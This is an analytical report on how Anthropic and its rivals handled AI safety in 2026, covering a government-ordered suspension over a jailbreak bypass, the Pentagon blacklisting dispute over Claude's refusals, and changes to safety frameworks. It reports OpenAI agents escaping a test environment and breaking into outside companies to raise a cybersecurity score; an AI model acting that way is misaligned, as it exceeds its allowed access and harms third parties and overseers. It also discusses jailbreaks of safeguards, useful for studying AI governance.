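Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic said that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

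Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the evidence. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration as Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

Thompson asked why a company that believes its technology is dangerous would fight a government trying to restrict it. Anthropic's answer about legal process is reasonable, since a secret finding gives a developer no standard to meet. But a developer can find fault with almost any procedure that takes its product off the market, so the answer would be more convincing if Anthropic had accepted a restriction it disliked under rules it considered fair.

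The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during routine coding, one of the main things customers pay Anthropic for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised government testers earlier access to the company's most capable models, help from its staff and a significant amount of computing power. Fortune (2026) called this a reset of sorts in a relationship that had already suffered from the Pentagon's action against the company.

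Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales when it restored the models. At its average rate for the quarter, it took in about $2.3 billion over 18 days, so each 1% of revenue lost to the shutdown came to about $23 million. The immediate loss was probably modest, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch to other Claude models. The damage to trust is harder to estimate. Businesses that had moved important work to Fable learned that it could become unavailable on a Friday evening, although the government could presumably shut down any American developer's models in the same way.

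The order casts some doubt on the idea that good practice spreads by example. US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had also been more open than it needed to be about the model's dangers, which probably made officials more alarmed when they heard about the bypass. A rival could reasonably conclude that it should test its models but say less about what it finds. It could also draw the better lesson that it should involve the government before a launch.

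### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic's rivals have followed it most clearly on shared standards, which cost little. Google joined Project Glasswing at the start. Along with Amazon, Microsoft and other partners, it is helping Anthropic to draft a common way of judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
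- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could discover it

The Amazon bypass would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same thing. If governments and developers had agreed on such a scale by June, Anthropic would have had a much stronger case for keeping Fable on sale.

To follow Anthropic on the expensive part, a rival would need to have a model as good at hacking as Mythos and keep it from paying customers until safeguards were ready. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale in June, could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, but those flaws were too simple to show whether a model was as good at hacking as Mythos. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the precaution.

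OpenAI did have models with strong hacking abilities soon afterwards. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Delaying a release would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during testing. Developers of models this capable have to protect outsiders from their own experiments as well as from misuse by their customers.

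If OpenAI or Google restricts a model because it is good at hacking, the company may be responding to the danger or to the government rather than to Anthropic's example. A rival would provide better evidence of imitation by waiting longer than officials asked, or by adopting a specific feature of Anthropic's approach, such as giving the model to defenders first.

Chinese developers limit what any American delay can achieve, because an attacker with unrestricted access to a model like GLM-5.3 no longer needs Mythos. A safety delay is most useful when a developer is well ahead, but the company has to release the model before rivals catch up if it wants to make money from it.

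Anthropic has since found a way to rely less on delays. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions, while the company sells the filtered version to everyone else. Vetting has the same drawbacks here as in biology, but rivals would find tiered access much easier to copy than nine weeks without sales.

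## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how the military could use Claude, not how thoroughly Anthropic tests it. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every business that supplies the armed forces. The case shows how expensive a safety position can become when a powerful customer objects to it.

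Testing played a small part in the dispute. Amodei told officials that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision. His objection to mass surveillance of Americans was mainly legal, because he thought existing law didn't address what AI makes possible, so a more reliable model would not resolve it.

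### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats nearly all of it as undisputed.

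In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

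Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

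Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's commercial revenue as well as its government sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in much of Anthropic's revenue, all supply the military. Taken literally, his order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic only from defence work. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the official handling them, emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

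### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 measure on military technology | A 2018 act on government purchasing |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
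| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: 2–1 for the government |
| The court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference, because it is easier to describe Anthropic as a person who might interfere with a system than as an adversary who might do so. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently.

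The government's case is strongest in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work.

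Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over the technology's lawful uses. The government's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

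NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have changed little in practice. But officials would still have had to agree with Anthropic about what the limits meant, possibly in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception.

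In California, Judge Rita Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. After delivering a model to the military, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government most often cited refusals that had affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had helped to fix that problem. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

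Lin's findings do more to rebut the fear that Anthropic would interfere with a model already in use than the fear about its next model. A developer could train a new model to refuse certain military tasks, and the buyer's tests might miss it, but this risk applies to any AI supplier. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

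The government's argument therefore justifies choosing another supplier much better than it justifies blacklisting Anthropic. Lin agreed that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere, but she objected to the much broader penalties, which she thought officials had imposed to make an example of a critic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

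By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) explains that the Pentagon can meanwhile keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and from the order as it applies to most of the civilian agencies Anthropic sued.

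### What the dispute cost, and what it brought in

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic took in nearly that much every day in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the whole agreement would barely have affected its finances. But the dispute also put at risk its sales to other agencies and to contractors that build Claude into their own products.

Some customers reacted before Lin's first ruling in March. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude.

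Anthropic told the court that if the full measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It also expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing over harm has a reason to give a high estimate, although Lin noted that the government hadn't rebutted this one. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, calling the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

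Anthropic's revenue has grown fast and shows no damage on that scale. The government argued similarly in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her injunction had restored the company's earlier position. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that it could afford its refusal while a court protected most of its business. Without that protection, its largest sales partners might have had to leave.

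Having a very good model also helped Anthropic, which would have had much less bargaining power if its model had been easy to replace. In April, while the government was still defending the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. The day after the ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store. This is one of the few signs of the public rewarding a developer for a safety position. But the chart ranks apps by recent downloads, not by how many people pay for them or keep using them, and Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses. Some people may also have downloaded Claude because it was in the news.

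In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan reports that customers might delay buying, not buy at all or demand extra contractual protections. The warning doesn't show how many customers have asked for such terms. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that the company saw a risk in the government's attitude towards it as well as in specific actions. The June export order made that warning more credible.

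### What OpenAI, Google and xAI did

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. These stated terms were close to Anthropic's position, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, Pentagon policy and its own technical safeguards to prevent the two uses.

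In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic lost. But the two companies' approaches did differ in substance. Amodei worried that the law had not kept up with how AI could be used for surveillance, and OpenAI's limit, which depended on existing law, does little to address that.

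xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. Hegseth's January order applied to any new AI contract with Google as well, so Google could not expect to keep limits that Anthropic had lost.

Anthropic's rivals were more willing to oppose its punishment than to adopt its terms. A company can object to the punishment and still be happy to sell AI for any lawful use. OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case in a personal capacity, but neither company filed one in its own name. Four technology trade groups did, including TechNet (2026). In California, trade groups wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

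The employees' brief is relevant to Amodei's theory that staff spread good practice. Some people at rival companies clearly sympathised with Anthropic, and similar feelings may be one reason OpenAI presented its agreement as containing the same principles. But those feelings didn't stop OpenAI from taking the contract on terms Anthropic had refused.

The invented example of the two firms shows why. When the delay was short, a firm did better by 2 if it tested than if it skipped testing. If a large customer imposes a penalty of more than 2 on the careful firm, that firm does better by skipping. The customer can impose such a penalty most easily when it can buy from someone else. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best American models or try to force the companies to supply them.

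Rivals may also have learned that arguing with the government in public is risky. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it openly, not just for its negotiating position. A company that quietly declined the same terms might have lost only the contract. But it would have set a much weaker example for other developers, because they wouldn't have known it had refused.

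## Written safety frameworks, from their spread after 2023 to their loosening in 2026

A written policy is much easier to copy than a refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. By early 2026 eleven other companies had safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is the best evidence Amodei has for a race to the top. But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part of the original RSP, its promise to stop if the necessary protections weren't ready.

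### How the first policy worked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. Under its if-then rules, if a model passed a certain threshold of ability, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place before continuing to train or release it. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models of the time needed ASL-2, and a model that could give serious help with biological weapons would need ASL-3. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

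Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, which is above the warning level but still well below the dangerous one.

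Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to pause if tests showed that a model needed the next level of protections and those protections weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had broken some of its own rules in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one subject it hadn't designed the tests to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It deserves credit for the admission, since outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay. But it then extended the three-month interval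 to six months, because the short interval had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could predict it reliably.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats the standard had to protect against. Anthropic argued that a dangerous model was more likely to reach many people through a jailbreak than through theft.

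### Who followed, and why

Amodei has said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta took 17.

| Date | Who | What they published or promised |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
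| May 2024 | 16 companies at the Seoul summit | A promise to publish frameworks by the Paris summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Their first frameworks (xAI's was a draft) |

The last two rows suggest that government pressure mattered a great deal. Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, and the Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first 11 days of that month. They could have imitated Anthropic at any time in the previous 16 months, so the Paris deadline explains their timing much better than Anthropic's example does.

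It is less clear whether OpenAI followed Anthropic. OpenAI published three months later, but the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Both companies had also been hearing about responsible scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, developed the idea with METR in 2023 and helped to pitch it, as he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). If METR persuaded the two companies separately, OpenAI didn't necessarily copy Anthropic.

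Anthropic's influence is easier to see in what the frameworks contain. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that many companies modelled theirs on the RSP. Anthropic and OpenAI also made it easier for governments to ask for such a document by showing that a company could write one. Karnofsky had hoped for this, since he thinks it is much easier for regulators to require what companies already do. The frameworks are therefore a better example of Amodei's public oversight channel than any he gave himself, because one company went first, and governments then took up the idea and got slower companies to follow. California, New York and the European Union have since written similar requirements into law.

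The companies copied the basic structure of setting capability thresholds and matching protections to them. Several also promised to stop developing a model if its risk was too high. OpenAI's first framework rated a model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below, and would continue developing only those rated high or below. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds they had set.

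However, a promise to stop costs a company nothing until a model reaches the threshold. Companies made these promises while they were free, so the spread of the promises is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy an expensive measure.

### Clauses that let a company lower its protections

From the beginning, the people behind these policies worried that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. METR's original proposal suggested letting a developer continue, as an exception, if it believed that the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

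The first version of Anthropic's framework had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much broader: Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. If it did, it promised to invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although the clause was in a footnote and many readers thought the pause commitment was binding.

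Google and OpenAI added clauses of their own within six months. In February 2025 the second version of Google's framework presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was more specific. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only on these terms:

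- it had rigorously confirmed what the other developer had done
- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it acknowledged the change publicly
- its safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safety standards only part of the way to those of the least careful developer, a limit that Anthropic's 2024 version lacked. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the terms.

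Google's and OpenAI's clauses came after Anthropic's broader one, and METR had recommended such exceptions to everyone in 2023. If the frameworks are evidence that good practice spreads by example, these clauses suggest that exceptions can too.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The following comparison draws mainly on Williams and Freund:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
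|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exception | No promise to pause |
| Preventing governments from stealing models | Expected at higher levels of ability | Only a recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has made the risk acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| Types of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
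| Overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Higher levels mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals |

Anthropic kept all the protections it already had, including ASL-3, but moved the more expensive measures for later models into a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. These include security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Level 4 is meant to protect against attackers backed by governments.

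The risk reports are a real addition. They cover every model when it is publicly released, and internal models if they pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into eight separate claims, so critics can challenge a specific one. It also includes Claude's review of the reasoning.

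The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly. By April it had achieved two. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is fairly easy because a company can launch a project without getting results. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The goal of automating attacks on its biology classifiers was more useful. It had a deadline and a measurable standard, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

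The rewritten policy also dropped any mention of cyberattacks, which the old one had listed as an ability to watch but not as a formal threshold. Six weeks later, Anthropic held Mythos back because of the danger of cyberattacks.

Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep acceptable. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise, but the commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds.

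### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on. The policy likewise argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence others.

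Karnofsky thinks the old policy was partly harmful, but he credits it with one clear success. In his view, researchers gave priority to the biology classifiers largely because the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks. Making the classifiers work took cooperation from many teams, including those that run the models, handle complaints and deal with the cloud companies. Because the goal was public and the company's leaders supported it, it was harder for any team to put the work off.

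Karnofsky thinks the next level, ASL-4, had the opposite effect. People generally understood it to mean protecting models from government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing this within two years. He saw no plausible way to manage it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Staff therefore had no realistic target, and the urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared.

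The promise also put pressure on the people interpreting the tests. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at enormous cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. This is his best argument, because a test is less trustworthy when the people who interpret it will suffer badly from one of the results.

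He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anybody else to act. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. But nine months after it activated ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might look as if it was raising a false alarm.

Version 3.0 took effect on the same day that an early version of Mythos became ready for internal use and Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Despite the suspicious timing, neither event is likely to be the main reason for the change, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year.

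### The critics' reply

Critics answered that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter said that when he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI forward, its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus to the mast. They had also invited him to hold the company to the policy. He argued that if Anthropic could change the promise at any time, it had never committed itself to anything. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

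Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says a pause by one company was never a central aim of these policies, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Others involved at the beginning put more weight on pausing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay by someone helping to refine and promote the idea, argued that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protections weren't ready. It also said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

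The record partly supports the critics. If a model could do a junior researcher's job, the old policy required Anthropic to show how it had made the risks of misalignment acceptable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Karnofsky would reply that this was the right time, because waiting until the last moment would have sent rivals a worse signal.

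Some critics also raised financial interests. One commenter noted that Amodei and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, would both become very rich when the company sold shares. That is a good reason for people who don't benefit from a change to judge it too, though it doesn't refute Karnofsky's arguments.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a harsher reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. He wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said beforehand that the policy was empty.

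The critics are right that a company can't bind itself with a document it is free to rewrite. Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would never have stopped for years on its own, whatever the document said. So the old promise seems to have been a weaker protection, and a weaker example to rivals, than many people thought, though it did help get the biology classifiers built.

Williams and Freund had a "rather negative" first reaction to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, using its exception and being tempted to play down the extra risk, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new reports, especially on internal models.

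Their remaining complaints are practical. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They say it could, without much difficulty, have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

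### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current at the beginning of December, has an appendix of three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in the same time.

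**If Anthropic has a clear lead**, it must delay its work until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A clear lead means that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes its lead is significant. If it were eight months ahead but needed a year to make its models safe enough, rivals would catch up and the promise would lapse before the work was finished.

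**If all serious competitors are careful**, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are under control. The obligation doesn't apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or if Anthropic lacks the evidence. The need for evidence is a serious limitation when companies keep much of their security and internal testing secret.

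If a rival adopts a measure that significantly reduces an important risk, and Anthropic could match it for about the same cost or less, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so, even if the measure is expensive. This applies to models at any level of ability, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. The commitment is unusual because it obliges Anthropic to follow its rivals as well as lead them. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a race to the top and want other companies to copy it.

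Anthropic's promises leave the largest gap in the most likely situation, where it is roughly level with several rivals and at least one of them is careless. The promises about leading and about careful competitors would not apply then. Anthropic would still have to carry out its own plans and report on the risks, and it says it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise requires it.

The reasoning behind the appendix is also in tension with Karnofsky's view. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone were careful. Karnofsky thinks the present situation is worse, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by anyone else as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises won't persuade those companies to hold back, and their behaviour will prevent Anthropic's own conditions from being met.

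### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic revised its definition of a doubling in the pace of AI progress in April and again in July, and the July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose that growth in effective compute would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI's help, but AI research tools kept it at ninefold. One year of ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, so the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) could have counted this as a doubling. Version 3.4 doesn't, because progress is no faster than it was before. Anthropic's sensible reason is that the threshold is supposed to detect AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, and the rate here is constant.

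On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

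This supports Karnofsky's argument about honest testing. Under the old policy, a similar finding about a model would have required Anthropic to pause, slow down or use its exception. Without that requirement, the company announced that it had crossed the threshold just before selling shares to the public, even though the finding might have alarmed investors.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced its pause in releases and its six-week training delay anyway. According to Lotz, Amodei said no security incident or credible sign of one had prompted the delay. His main reasons were security and alignment, the kind of reasons that would have required a pause under the old policy.

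Anthropic still paused after withdrawing the promise. Under the old policy, the pause would have lasted until the protections met a standard that Anthropic had set in advance, but now the company can end the pause whenever it is satisfied. Rivals that want to follow this example can copy the pause, but they have no rule to adopt.

### Did rivals weaken theirs?

Williams and Freund feared other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Karnofsky hoped others would adopt similar policies. He thought they would lose little by giving up promises to pause that they were never going to keep, and could gain a lot by publishing risk reports and roadmaps. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

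Google and OpenAI's best-documented loosening came about a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, which therefore can't have caused it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework added the clause about rivals and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four kinds of risk in the first version. Anthropic later retreated further than they had on pausing, but was more open about it.

It remains unsettled whether version 3.0 led anyone to weaken a framework between February and December 2026. A change that cited Anthropic's reasoning, or that dropped a promise to stop without adding new reports, would be good evidence for what Williams and Freund feared. A change in wording alone would be weaker evidence, because every developer faces the same competition and could reach the same conclusion independently. Several laws now require large developers to publish their frameworks, so companies can't abandon them as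 easily as they could in 2024, though they can still make the promises vaguer.

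## What OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers test and publish

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Google were testing their models about as thoroughly as Anthropic. Meta was some way behind, and xAI and the Chinese developers published little evidence of serious testing. OpenAI halted part of its training that summer, and by October it had published 19 cases of its own models misbehaving. These steps demanded far more of OpenAI than writing a safety framework, but both followed an accident, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced it.

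### Late and missing reports in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said they had been given six months. OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests and still checked thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can save a lot of time, as Anthropic later found with its biology classifiers. But automated tests detect only the kinds of problems their designers expected, and a tester who has only days has little time to investigate anything unexpected.

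Three releases that year added to the doubts, because the safety report came late or not at all. Each company reported on time for a later model:

| Developer | Release | Safety report | Later release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About three weeks late | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Same day |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | GPT-5, August 2025 | Same day |
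| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | About six weeks late | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a system card. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it, and the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit.

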